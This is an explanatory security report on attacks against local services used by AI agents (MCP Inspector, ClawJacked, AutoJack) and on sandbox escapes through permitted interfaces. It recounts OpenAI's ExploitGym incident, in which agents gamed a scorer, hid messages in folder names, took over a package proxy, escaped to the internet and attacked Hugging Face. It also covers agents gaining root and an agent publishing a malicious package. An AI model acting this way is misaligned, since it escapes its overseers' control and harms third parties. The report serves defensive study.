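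Between June 2025 and June 2026, researchers described three attacks of this kind on software for AI agents. The attacks on the MCP Inspector and OpenClaw needed a person to visit a malicious website. In AutoJack, an attack on Microsoft's AutoGen Studio, an AI agent opened the malicious page.

### How a web page contacts a local service

Under browsers' same-origin policy, a script from one origin normally cannot read data from another unless the other server permits it in its reply, a mechanism called cross-origin resource sharing (CORS). But the browser will still send many simple requests to the other site, even if it does not let the script read the reply. If a local service runs a command as soon as a request arrives, withholding the reply does not prevent the command from running.

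WebSockets give a malicious page more freedom because browsers do not apply CORS to WebSocket connections, as Luz (2026) explains in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, a paper from the company Oasis Security. The browser sends the page's origin when it opens the connection, and the server has to decide whether to accept the connection. If the server ignores the origin, a script on any website can send it commands and read the responses, an attack known as cross-site WebSocket hijacking.

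### How DNS rebinding works

An attacker can also get around the same-origin policy with DNS rebinding, which GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* describes. DNS translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses. The attack works because an origin contains a site's name but not its numeric address.

The victim opens a page on a domain the attacker controls, and the browser loads a script from the attacker's server. The attacker then changes the domain's DNS record to point to the victim's machine. When the script next contacts the domain, the browser may look up the name again and connect to a local service. The scheme, host and port have not changed, so the browser treats the local service as part of the attacker's site and lets the script read its replies.

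### What Origin and Host checks stop

A service can detect both attacks by checking two headers (labelled fields at the start of a web request), as Chrome's debugging port does. Origin identifies the page's site, and Host gives the name of the server the browser is trying to contact. A page's scripts cannot change either header.

Suppose a service listens on port 8081 of the loopback address, and an attacker owns attacker.example. The headers would look like this:

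| Source of the request | Host | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The service's own web page | localhost:8081 | http://localhost:8081 |
| Attacker's page contacting localhost directly | localhost:8081 | https://attacker.example |
| Attacker's page after DNS rebinding | attacker.example:8081 | http://attacker.example:8081, or none |
| A program other than a browser | Anything | Anything, or none |

Checking the Host header stops DNS rebinding because the header still contains the attacker's domain, but it does not stop a page that contacts localhost directly, since the header is then correct. Checking the Origin header stops the direct WebSocket connection. It also stops many requests after rebinding, but browsers omit the Origin header from some requests they consider within one site. A service that accepts requests without an Origin header, perhaps because command-line programs use it, would let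 those through.

Neither check works against ordinary programs. CodeGuru's *WebSockets Meets Security* quotes the WebSocket standard's warning that a non-browser client can send any origin.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the MCP standard that covers tool servers contacted over the web, requires servers to validate the Origin header and refuse invalid origins. It recommends, but does not require, that local servers listen only on localhost and that servers authenticate their callers. The Origin check is fairly effective because the July 2026 version sends every message as a POST request, and browsers include the header in POST requests even within one site.

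### The MCP Inspector accepted commands from anyone

Anthropic's MCP Inspector helps developers test tool servers. Its web interface runs in the developer's browser and connects to the tool server through a local proxy. The proxy can start the tool server by running a command it receives in a request.

Before version 0.14.1, the proxy ran such commands for anyone who could contact it. The security company Tenable found that it required no authentication, accepted connections on all the machine's addresses, allowed requests from every origin and did not check the Host header. An attacker on the same network could connect directly. A malicious website could send the command through a developer's browser, or use DNS rebinding if the browser and operating system allowed it. Either way, the command ran with the proxy's permissions.

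The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Developers were downloading the Inspector more than 38,000 times a week when Tenable wrote about it. Some may not have realised they were running it, because a development command in the official Python toolkit for MCP starts it automatically (Lumelsky, 2025, *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*). Lumelsky, a researcher at Oligo Security, also found copies open to the internet.

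Restricting the proxy to loopback would have stopped the direct connections but not the attacks from malicious websites. Lumelsky demonstrated the website attack by sending requests to 0.0.0.0. Some browsers and operating systems send requests for that address to the local machine, which let the attack get past browser protections for private networks.

In version 0.14.1, Anthropic made the Inspector listen only on localhost, accept only local origins that use its web interface's port, and require a random session token unless the developer turns that requirement off. Anthropic told Lumelsky, who reported the flaw in April 2025, that another researcher had reported it on 26 March. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits Rémy Marot of Tenable.

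Lumelsky wrote that the new origin check completely removed the browser-based attacks from public websites. But GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package* describes a later flaw that let an attacker get a script into the Inspector's own page. If a developer connected the Inspector to a malicious tool server, that server could return a redirect address containing the script, which could then use the proxy to run commands on the developer's machine. An origin check cannot stop this because the script runs in a page with the correct origin, and a token is little help if the page holds it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.16.6 by validating redirect addresses.

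### MCP toolkits left rebinding protection off

Developers usually build tool servers with a software development kit (SDK), so an unsafe default in an SDK can affect many products. Several official MCP SDKs left DNS rebinding protection for local servers off by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail* describes this flaw in the TypeScript SDK before version 1.24.0, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) describes it in the Python SDK. According to the security company Mondoo, the Go SDK had the same default until version 1.4.0, which turns the protection on automatically for servers that listen on localhost.

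These flaws affected servers that ran on localhost without authentication and received requests over HTTP. In MCP's stdio mode, the client starts the tool server and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output. The server opens no port, so a web page cannot connect to it. Chrome's debugging pipe also works without opening a port.

The Rust kit did not check the Host header before version 1.4.0, released in April 2026. The maintainer DaleSeo (2026) reported in *DNS rebinding vulnerability in rmcp Streamable HTTP server transport* that a malicious website could use any tool on a vulnerable local server, including a shell if the server offered one. The kit now accepts only local host names by default. DaleSeo left the Origin check for later because the Host check is enough to stop rebinding, but the MCP standard requires the Origin check. Without it, protection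 from pages that contact localhost directly depends on the browser's CORS rules.

Other developers kept an unsafe default to avoid breaking existing installations. MCP Toolbox for Databases, a server that connects agents to databases, added a list of permitted hosts in version 0.25.0. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624* explains that this list and the older list of permitted origins both accept everything by default, although the server prints a warning when it starts. An operator who installs the update therefore still has to fill in the lists. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026), an entry in a Spanish public catalogue of flaws, rates this one critical.

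### ClawJacked exploited exceptions for local callers

OpenClaw already had several defences against the kind of attack that worked on the Inspector. Its gateway, the program that coordinates the assistant, listened on loopback by default and required a token or password. It also checked some callers' origins, limited password guesses and asked the user to approve new devices. Luz found that a malicious website could get past these defences because each had an exception that applied to the attacker's script. The attack became known as ClawJacked.

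The gateway checked the origin only when a client identified itself as the web dashboard or chat widget. OpenClaw's developers considered the check unnecessary for command-line programs and native apps, which do not run in a browser. However, the gateway did not verify the client's type, so a script on a web page could identify itself as the command-line program. The browser still sent the page's real origin, but the gateway ignored it.

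The gateway also treated every connection from a loopback address as local, including those from the user's browser. It approved new local devices without asking the user. Its limit of ten password attempts a minute, followed by a five-minute lockout, did not apply to local connections.

In Luz's tests, a script in a browser made more than 300 guesses a second, enough to try 10,000 common passwords in about 30 seconds. If the lockout had allowed only ten guesses every five minutes, trying them all would have taken about three and a half days. The attack therefore threatened users with common passwords, but a long random token would have been impractical to guess even at the higher speed.

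A successful attacker gained administrator access to the gateway. They could read the user's conversations, give the agent instructions, schedule tasks and send commands to connected devices, within the limits set on each device. OpenClaw released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of Luz's report.

If the gateway had checked every Origin header it received, the malicious site could not have passed itself off as a command-line program. Command-line programs usually send no Origin header, so they could still have connected, but the header sent by the browser would have identified the malicious site.

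### Browsers now ask for permission

When Luz published the paper in February 2026, Chrome, Edge and most Firefox configurations let a secure public website open a WebSocket to the user's machine without warning. Safari blocked the connection because it was unencrypted. Chrome 142 had introduced a permission prompt for other requests from public websites to local addresses, and Chrome 147 extended the prompt to WebSockets, according to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026). QZ, whose desktop program communicates with websites through such connections, gave 7 April 2026 as the start of the rollout.

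MDN's guide *Local network access* explains that browsers with this feature sort addresses into public, local and loopback. A public site needs the user's permission to contact a local or loopback address, and only pages loaded over a secure connection can get this permission. This should make DNS rebinding harder, because the browser also checks the address that a name resolves to.

The prompt reduces the risk, but a service still needs its own checks. A user may click "Allow", especially since some legitimate websites make local connections. In Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), a developer put WebSocket connections to local addresses at roughly 0.1% in Chrome's usage statistics and said that some came from websites trying to detect fraud. The restrictions do not apply in Android WebView, which displays web pages inside Android apps.

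When an agent is using the browser, there may be no person to answer the permission prompt. Some automated browsers treat no answer as a refusal, which blocks the attack but can also break legitimate tasks. An operator might then grant the permission in advance. An agent that controls the whole desktop might be able to click "Allow" itself.

### AutoJack used an agent's browser

In June 2026, Microsoft described AutoJack, an attack in which a web page uses an agent's browser to run programs on a developer's computer. The attack targeted AutoGen Studio, an interface for building and testing agents with AutoGen, Microsoft Research's open-source framework.

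Microsoft's researchers built an agent that summarised web pages and ran it on the same machine as AutoGen Studio. They gave the agent the address of a malicious page, which its browser loaded. A script in the page opened a WebSocket to AutoGen Studio and made it start the Windows calculator under the developer's account. An attacker could have started a more harmful program instead. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft knew of no real attacks.

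Once the agent's browser loads the malicious page, its script carries out the attack without the model having to follow any instructions there. An attacker might use a prompt injection elsewhere to get the agent to open the page. Microsoft notes that its prompt injection filter can catch that injection but does not intercept the script.

AutoJack depended on three weaknesses in the part of AutoGen Studio that handled MCP connections.

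*The origin check was not enough for an agent.* AutoGen Studio accepted WebSocket connections only from localhost origins. Microsoft says this would stop a malicious page in a person's browser but not one in the agent's browser, because whatever the agent loads inherits the machine's local identity. That is hard to reconcile with Luz's account, which says browsers send the page's origin even when the target service is on the same machine. If so, a page from a public website should have failed the check whether a person or an agent opened it. A page served from the local machine would have passed, and so would a program the agent ran outside the browser, since it could send any origin. Microsoft lists such code-execution tools among the ways an agent could reach the service, so the check was inadequate even if Microsoft's explanation of the browser's behaviour is wrong.

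AutoGen Studio's central login check skipped MCP addresses because the code that handled those connections was supposed to do its own check, but it never did. A developer who turned on GitHub login, for example, protected ordinary web requests but left the MCP route open. OpenClaw made a similar mistake by placing its live-view helper route ahead of its authentication check.

AutoGen Studio can start a tool server as a local program, as the MCP Inspector does. It took the command from the web address that the caller used to open the WebSocket, and ran it without checking that the program was a tool server. Anyone who could reach the MCP route could therefore run any program that the developer could run.

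### How AutoGen Studio's developers fixed it

The developers changed how AutoGen Studio receives the command. A caller now submits the tool server's settings in an ordinary web request, and AutoGen Studio stores them under a random identifier. The caller then supplies only that identifier when it opens the WebSocket. AutoGen Studio removes the settings when it uses them and rejects unknown identifiers, so a malicious page can no longer put a command in the WebSocket address.

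They also removed the login exception for MCP routes. Microsoft explains that the central login check cannot control the opening of a WebSocket the way it controls an ordinary request. The command now arrives in an ordinary request, so with the exception gone, the login check can stop an unauthorised caller.

This protection works only if the developer turns on authentication, and AutoGen Studio also has a mode with no login. Neither change limits which programs AutoGen Studio can start. Microsoft separately advises developers of agent applications to allow only approved programs to run as tool servers. This would limit the damage if an attacker passed the login check or the developer had turned it off.

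### Which AutoGen Studio packages were affected

Microsoft and The Hacker News disagree about whether the vulnerable code reached the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository for Python packages. Microsoft says that no PyPI release contained it and that only people who built AutoGen Studio from its development code were at risk. To confirm this, Microsoft inspected version 0.4.2.2, the current stable release, and found no MCP route.

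The Hacker News agrees about that version, but it downloaded and inspected two pre-release packages on PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable route in both. It reported that the developers had not withdrawn them. Python's installer skips pre-releases unless the user asks for them, so people who installed AutoGen Studio in the usual way were safe. But the pre-releases contradict Microsoft's broader statement that the affected code never appeared in a published package.

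In June 2026, PyPI had no fixed version for people who had installed those pre-releases. The Hacker News advised them to use the fixed source code from GitHub. They could also return to the stable release if they did not need MCP support.

### Separating the browser from local services

Microsoft advises against running AutoGen Studio on the same machine as an agent that browses untrusted pages. If the agent's browser runs in a separate container or virtual machine, it has its own loopback address, so a page that contacts localhost reaches that container or virtual machine instead of the developer's tools. The operator also has to block the browser from reaching those tools through their network addresses.

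The research company runs the agent's browser and shell in the same container. If the company added a tool server on the container's loopback address, any page the agent opened could try to contact it. Checking the Host and Origin headers would stop many of these attempts, but a malicious package or the agent's own shell could forge both headers. The tool server would need either a token that those programs could not read or a separate container.

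The table shows how well each defence protects a local service from the four possible misusers. "Separate machine" means the service runs on a different computer, virtual machine or container from the agent and its browser.

| Defence | Outsider on the network | Web page the agent opens | Another process on the machine | The agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback binding | Stops direct connections, unless a relay forwards them | No protection | No protection | No protection |
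| Origin check | No protection, because a program can send any origin | Stops cross-site WebSockets and some DNS rebinding | No protection | No protection if the agent can run its own programs |
| Host check | No protection, because a program can send any host name | Stops DNS rebinding but not direct requests to localhost | No protection | No protection if the agent can run its own programs |
| Token | Stops callers who do not have it | Stops the page unless its script can obtain the token | Stops processes that cannot read it | Stops the agent only if neither it nor its harness has the token |
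| Separate machine | No protection without a firewall or authentication | Stops requests to localhost; a firewall must block other routes | Stops processes on the agent's machine if a firewall blocks them | Limits the agent to the connections the operator allows |

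## How can an agent get out through interfaces it was meant to have?

An agent can get out of a sandbox without breaking its isolation by taking over a service that the operator lets it contact. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they reached the internet through a package proxy and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Less obviously, an agent can write a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs, or send data to a permitted server that passes it on.

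### What the package proxy was for

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to attack programs through specified vulnerabilities. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, describes containers with tools such as a shell, Python and a browser, and separate controls that limited each container's network access.

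OpenAI gave the containers a package proxy, an internal copy of JFrog's Artifactory, instead of letting them download software packages from public registries. OpenAI intended this to reduce the containers' contact with the outside world and make installation more reliable.

Installing a package only requires downloading files. But Artifactory could also store files, create accounts, issue access tokens and run plugins, and it had its own internet connection. The agents eventually used all of these.

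### Many workloads shared one credential

Many of the containers logged in to the proxy with the same credential. OpenAI's timeline calls it a "reader" credential, but it also let agents leave files on the proxy. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a protein database file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. According to OpenAI, the agents did not need to exploit a vulnerability to exchange messages this way, because the credential already gave them enough access.

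A credential that really allowed only reading would have stopped the agents from leaving files, but in July they found another way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents created folders whose names contained messages, using only the permissions needed to install packages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

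Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could also see which packages others had fetched. Giving each agent its own credential would have helped OpenAI trace the messages to their senders, but the agents could still have read them.

### Administrative routes within the agents' reach

The agents could also send requests to the proxy's administrative routes, the web addresses for managing its accounts, tokens and settings. On 26 June, they used one of these routes to turn the shared credential into administrator access.

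GitLab explains the flaw, CVE-2026-65616, which has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. An access token lists what its holder may do, and a signature lets the server detect changes to that list. The server did not check the signature when renewing tokens, so an agent with limited access could obtain an administrator token. The agents then created accounts and installed plugins that ran commands on the proxy server.

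GitLab points out that a program installing packages has no reason to use the administrative or token-renewal routes. OpenAI could have blocked both for the containers without affecting installation. This would have stopped the agents from using the renewal flaw even before anyone had reported it.

### The proxy had its own internet connection

OpenAI had blocked direct internet access from the containers, but the proxy needed a connection to fetch packages. By 26 May, agents had found a way to make the proxy fetch other web addresses too. This was server-side request forgery, and it made the proxy a confused deputy.

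An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network for open ports. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym test that was using the proxy as a message board and a route into the network, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

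### OpenAI repaired the proxy, and agents found another flaw

The agents' heavy use of the proxy brought it down late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised account and the plugins. They took the server offline and brought a rebuilt one online early on 6 July. OpenAI made several changes over those two days, but the agents found ways around most of them:

| Weakness | Change by 6 July | What agents did afterwards |
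|---|---|---|
| Many workloads shared one credential | Removed it from new workloads | Obtained anonymous access tokens that lasted a year |
| The token-renewal route could give administrator access | Blocked the vulnerable routes | Reached the token service through the proxy's web interface, but failed at first to become administrators |
| The proxy could fetch addresses unrelated to packages | Restricted the types of request agents could send | Reached the internet through another flaw |
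| Agents could leave messages for one another | None aimed at messages | Put messages in folder names |

The first three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt proxy failed. But just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), about 47 hours after the proxy came back online, agents loaded a public bug-tracking page. On 13 July, they exploited another flaw to run code on the proxy and steal the key it used to sign tokens. They could then make their own administrator tokens.

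GitLab's account, published before OpenAI's technical report, treats the token-renewal flaw as part of the July escape. According to OpenAI's timeline, that flaw was used on 26 June and fixed on 6 July, and the July escape used a separate flaw.

On 9 July, two agents independently gained root access (full administrative control) on the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. Even with root access, one of them could not connect directly to the internet because OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. Those controls allowed traffic to the proxy, so the agent got out through it instead.

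Once online, agents looked for material related to their tasks. They found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public and used them together with vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents might be responsible.

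### A sandbox inherits the reach of its services

The incident supports GitLab's warning that an agent gains the connections of any destination it takes over. Even a short list of permitted addresses can therefore give an agent access to much more than those addresses.

The research company's firewall, for example, allows programs in the container, other than the browser, to contact only the package proxy. Suppose that proxy can reach the internet and the company's payroll database. An agent that took over the proxy could then reach them too, even though neither is on the container's list of allowed destinations. To assess the sandbox, the company has to check what the proxy can contact, and then what each of those systems can contact if an agent could take it over as well.

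GitLab recommends limiting the proxy's outbound connections to the registries it serves. This would have kept OpenAI's agents from loading the bug-tracking page, but it might not have stopped every misuse, because anyone with an account on a registry may be able to upload files to it. OpenAI's agents used a stranger's account on an outside file-hosting platform to store data and attack code, and made the proxy fetch some of it. If that platform was one of the permitted registries, the restriction would have allowed the connection.

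GitLab also advises operators to treat any internal service as internet-facing if untrusted code can reach it. Companies often protect internal services less carefully because they expect only employees and their own programs to connect, but an agent that searches for flaws is more like an attacker on the public internet.

OpenAI found more of these routes after removing the package proxy from its research containers. In September, an agent in training used a misconfigured DNS lookup service to contact an outside chatbot. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) reports that OpenAI then tested its defences with agents, which found routes to the internet through metrics, logging and authentication services. In one test, an agent reached a blocked part of the metrics service through a connection the firewall allowed, then made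 the service fetch a web address.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. But its environments still need some supporting services, which an agent might attack.

### A browser that ran with root privileges

An interface can also give an agent too much power inside the sandbox. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a social media site within the test environment and make it show a particular update time. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser ran with root privileges, used the browser to give itself root access, and then changed the time through a running program.

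OpenAI made a design error by running the browser as root, which violated the principle of least privilege and meant that limits on the agent's own account had little effect. The browser could have run under an ordinary account, because displaying and operating a website does not require root access.

The same mistake could undermine the research company's container. If the shell runs under a restricted account but Chrome runs as root, a script started from the shell could use the debugging port to make Chrome open files that the restricted account cannot read. The script would still be inside the container, but root access would give it more ways to attack the container.

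The training system rewarded the agent for completing the task, which could make similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the hacking in July. It found that the model probed infrastructure outside its tasks more often as training went on.

### Why the agents looked for a way out

The agents were trying to pass their tests, some of which may have been impossible. They had no instructions from an outside attacker.

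OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. Time could also explain part of the difference. Agents joined the board more often when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer, and an agent that cannot solve its task has more time to find the board. But other cases also suggest that obstacles led agents to misuse the proxy. On 8 May, for instance, an agent tried to get internet access through the proxy because its spreadsheet task depended on online documents that it could not open.

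Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to use Hugging Face to learn how the scorer, the program that marked their work, operated.

Agents proved they had solved an ExploitGym task by submitting a secret string. Within hours of setting up the main message board, they had worked out how to generate these strings without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each string, so they searched Hugging Face for information about it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented that check, in which case the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

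Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which gives some support to their account of the motive. However, they had only six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not investigate the earlier training incidents, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

By either account, the agents turned to the proxy when they had no legitimate way to succeed. An operator can accidentally create the same situation by leaving out a file or providing a broken tool. The research company's agent might face this if the firewall blocked a website with the figures it needed.

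### How much the production harness and prompt helped

The agents in the July tests ran without the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's commercial products. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents working on ExploitGym compromised infrastructure outside their task. With the commercial harness and prompt, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its level under the simpler prompts OpenAI uses to test research models.

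This is a large reduction, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says only that the rate "can" fall this far. Its report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness for Codex, its coding agent, in another. The report does not give the underlying rates or separate the effect of the harness from that of the prompt. A prompt injection might override the prompt, so it is unclear how well the protection would hold against an attacker.

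Even a low rate may be too high when many agents run at once. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, that about 1,200 of them joined the main message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly, about seven agents would still have attacked. One agent started the main board, and hundreds of others then used what its members discovered.

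OpenAI also cannot rely on production safeguards when it measures what a model can do without them, so the sandbox in those tests has to contain an agent that may be looking for a way out. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises a review by OWASP, a software security organisation, which concluded that restrictions in prompts cannot reliably contain agents on their own. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers said that better security controls would not be enough by themselves either, as agents become more capable. A model that tries to escape less often still needs a secure sandbox.

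### Files that trusted programs later run

An agent without a network connection may still be able to affect programs outside its sandbox if they read its files. During the OpenAI incident, agents tried this by replacing a trusted container image in the package proxy's storage with one they controlled. A system that requested the trusted image would have received and run theirs instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any system did so.

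In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security describe similar problems in coding assistants. They found seven ways around the sandboxes of Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. These assistants run on developers' own computers, and their sandboxes generally let the agent change files in the project folder while protecting the rest of the machine.

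An agent can get out of the sandbox by changing project files, because programs outside it treat some of those files as instructions. For example, Cursor's Python extension looks for a project's Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, and starts it automatically. A misled agent could change the interpreter, which is in a folder the agent is allowed to write to, and the extension would then run the changed version outside the sandbox.

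Four of the seven flaws worked through files in this way. The last three in the table had other causes:

| Product | What went wrong | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent could change | Fixed |
| Cursor | The editor ran commands from a settings file in the project | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The sandbox protected Git settings only in folders with the usual name, and the Git extension ran a program named in other settings | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
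| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task that the agent had defined in a settings file | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Codex | A list of safe commands allowed a Git command by name, without checking its options | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could give instructions to Docker, which ran outside the sandbox with greater powers | Fixed |
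| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox allowed everything that its rules did not specifically block | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |

Like the flaw in OpenAI's package proxy, the Docker flaw let the agent use the powers of a service outside the sandbox. Docker legitimately accepts requests from programs on the developer's machine, but it should not have accepted them from a sandboxed agent.

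Google lowered the severity of the Antigravity flaws because it considered them hard to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a project containing a prompt injection. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google had not patched either flaw. It also reported Pillar's reply that developers using these assistants face this risk every day. Pillar sells software for monitoring such activity, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but other vendors' fixes support its technical findings.

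The disagreement continued in October, when Forever Security published research on browsers built into coding assistants. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a malicious project file opened in the browser could read files elsewhere on the developer's disk. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because developers must first confirm that they trust the project folder. But Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's.

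Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research for Forever, replied that everyone clicks "Trust" because an assistant is unusable without it. Asking for trust only once is also a weakness, because the developer approves the folder before the agent starts work and the agent can add or change files afterwards.

Cohen and colleagues recommend that vendors run these helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. They also want assistants to ask for approval before an agent changes a file that can make another program run. The research company could face the same problem if an employee copied the agent's whole project folder to a laptop and opened it in a code editor. Copying only the finished analysis, as plain text, would leave behind any files that the editor might run.

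The program that runs an agent's file may belong to another organisation. SC Media describes an Anthropic test in which the setup instructions mentioned a software package that did not exist. The agent, a version of Claude, published a malicious package on the public Python Package Index, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A security scanner that installed it exposed credentials, which the agent then used to enter a security company's systems.

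### A permitted server that passes data on

A network filter can block every connection to a forbidden address and still let data out. Vercel Sandbox, a hosting company's service for running code in isolation, lets customers choose which domains a sandbox may contact, and Vercel told customers that it denied everything else by default. Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security company AIR had found a way around this restriction. AIR published the method on 12 October.

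AIR's method used digital certificates, which computers exchange to prove their identity when they set up encrypted connections. The researchers designed a certificate that code in the sandbox could send to a permitted server. When the server processed the certificate, it contacted an attacker's server and passed on information from the sandbox. The server probably made this connection because certificates can contain web addresses where the recipient can look up details needed to check them.

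The filter allowed the traffic because the sandbox had contacted only a permitted server. That server was a confused deputy, like OpenAI's package proxy, but the agent did not have to take it over. Operators would miss this kind of leak if they considered only which services an agent could break into, and not which services might make connections in response to something the agent sends.

As Smalley describes it, the flaw could let out data such as a password or access key, but it did not give the agent general internet access. AIR had found no real attacks but could not rule them out, and thought the flaw had existed for a long time.

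Vercel did not immediately respond to a request for comment, so Smalley gives its position only through AIR. Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, said Vercel needed time to develop a patch and did not yet know how it would work. Vercel had offered researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking its sandbox, in a programme due to end on 1 September, but the flaw was still open six weeks later. The company was aware of the general problem, and its *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* warns that untrusted code needs only one network path that the sandbox's designers overlooked.

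Keeping secrets out of the sandbox leaves less for such a channel to leak, but the service that holds them then needs protection too. Docker Sandboxes uses a proxy on the host computer to log in to outside services, so the agent never receives the real access keys. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* describes a flaw in this arrangement, CVE-2026-136998, which Docker fixed on 30 November 2026. A change to a third-party agent kit, an add-on for the sandbox, could send keys to destinations the developer had never approved. Version 0.55.0 makes the proxy enforce the approved destinations for each key.

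## How should a caller prove that it may use an interface?

A caller should prove its identity with a credential that the operator issues for one session and that untrusted code cannot read. The credential might be a token (a random string) or a cryptographic key. Authentication uses the credential to establish who the caller is, and authorization then decides what the caller may do. OpenClaw's control bridge, the MCP Inspector and AutoGen Studio all carried out commands without authenticating the sender.

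### Avoid opening a port where possible

A service has fewer callers to check if most programs cannot connect to it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends that tool servers on a user's machine communicate over stdio, so that only the client can connect to them. Chrome's debugging pipe has the same advantage.

A pipe is awkward if the two programs start separately. They can instead use a Unix domain socket, which is a connection point that appears in the file system like a file. The operating system checks the file's permissions before letting a program connect. On Linux, the service can also look up which user account the caller runs under. Other machines and web pages cannot connect to the socket directly, the latter because browsers don't let scripts open Unix domain sockets.

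These permissions apply per account, so if the agent's shell runs under the same account as the harness's helper program, a malicious package started from that shell can use the socket too. The shell needs its own account, without root privileges or access to the socket.

### Give each session its own secret

If an interface needs a network port, for example because the harness runs on another machine, the service should refuse to start until it has a credential, as OpenClaw's bridge now does. That credential should not be a published default. Agent-Sandbox's *API Reference*, the documentation of an open-source sandbox server (separate from the Kubernetes project with a similar name), lists a default system token. If an operator leaves that token active, anyone who has read the page and can reach the server has a working credential.

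It is safer for the program that creates the sandboxes to generate a new random token for each one. A token of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so guessing it at the 300 attempts a second that Luz achieved against OpenClaw would take about 2 × 10²⁸ years on average. An attacker who steals the token gets into only one sandbox, whereas the credential that OpenAI's containers shared worked for many workloads.

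The service has to check the token on every route. Developers can do this most reliably by placing one check ahead of all the routes, without exemptions like AutoGen Studio's, so that it also covers routes they add later.

A script in a web page cannot add an authorization header when it opens a WebSocket, so developers often put the token in the web address, where it can leak into logs, as OpenClaw's live-view password could. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) forbids tokens in the query string. A viewer page can instead send the token as its first message, and the service can ignore other messages until the token arrives. A WebSocket can stay open for hours, so the service has to close it when the token expires.

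Checking only at start-up causes a similar problem. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent that handles customer-support tickets. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses. Because the agent relies on stored permission decisions, the attacker can use the agent to call account-management functions that should have required a new check each time.

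The token should expire when the session ends. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards institute, says that organisations often run short-lived agents with long-lived keys. Most such keys and tokens are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend methods such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which the caller also signs each request with a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot produce the signature.

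### Separate the supervisor, the harness and the agent

The research agent's sandbox has three legitimate kinds of caller: the supervisor, the harness, and the agent, whose commands the harness sends.

If all three used one password, the company could not tell from its logs whether a person or the model had submitted a form. It could not cut off a misbehaving agent without also locking out the supervisor trying to stop it. And if the agent got hold of the password, it could approve its own requests.

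The agent needs an identity even though it should never hold a credential. The harness can keep one credential for actions the model chooses and another for administrative work, such as deleting a sandbox. A prompt injection that produces a harmful browser command then cannot use the administrative credential, provided the harness never attaches that credential to the model's requests.

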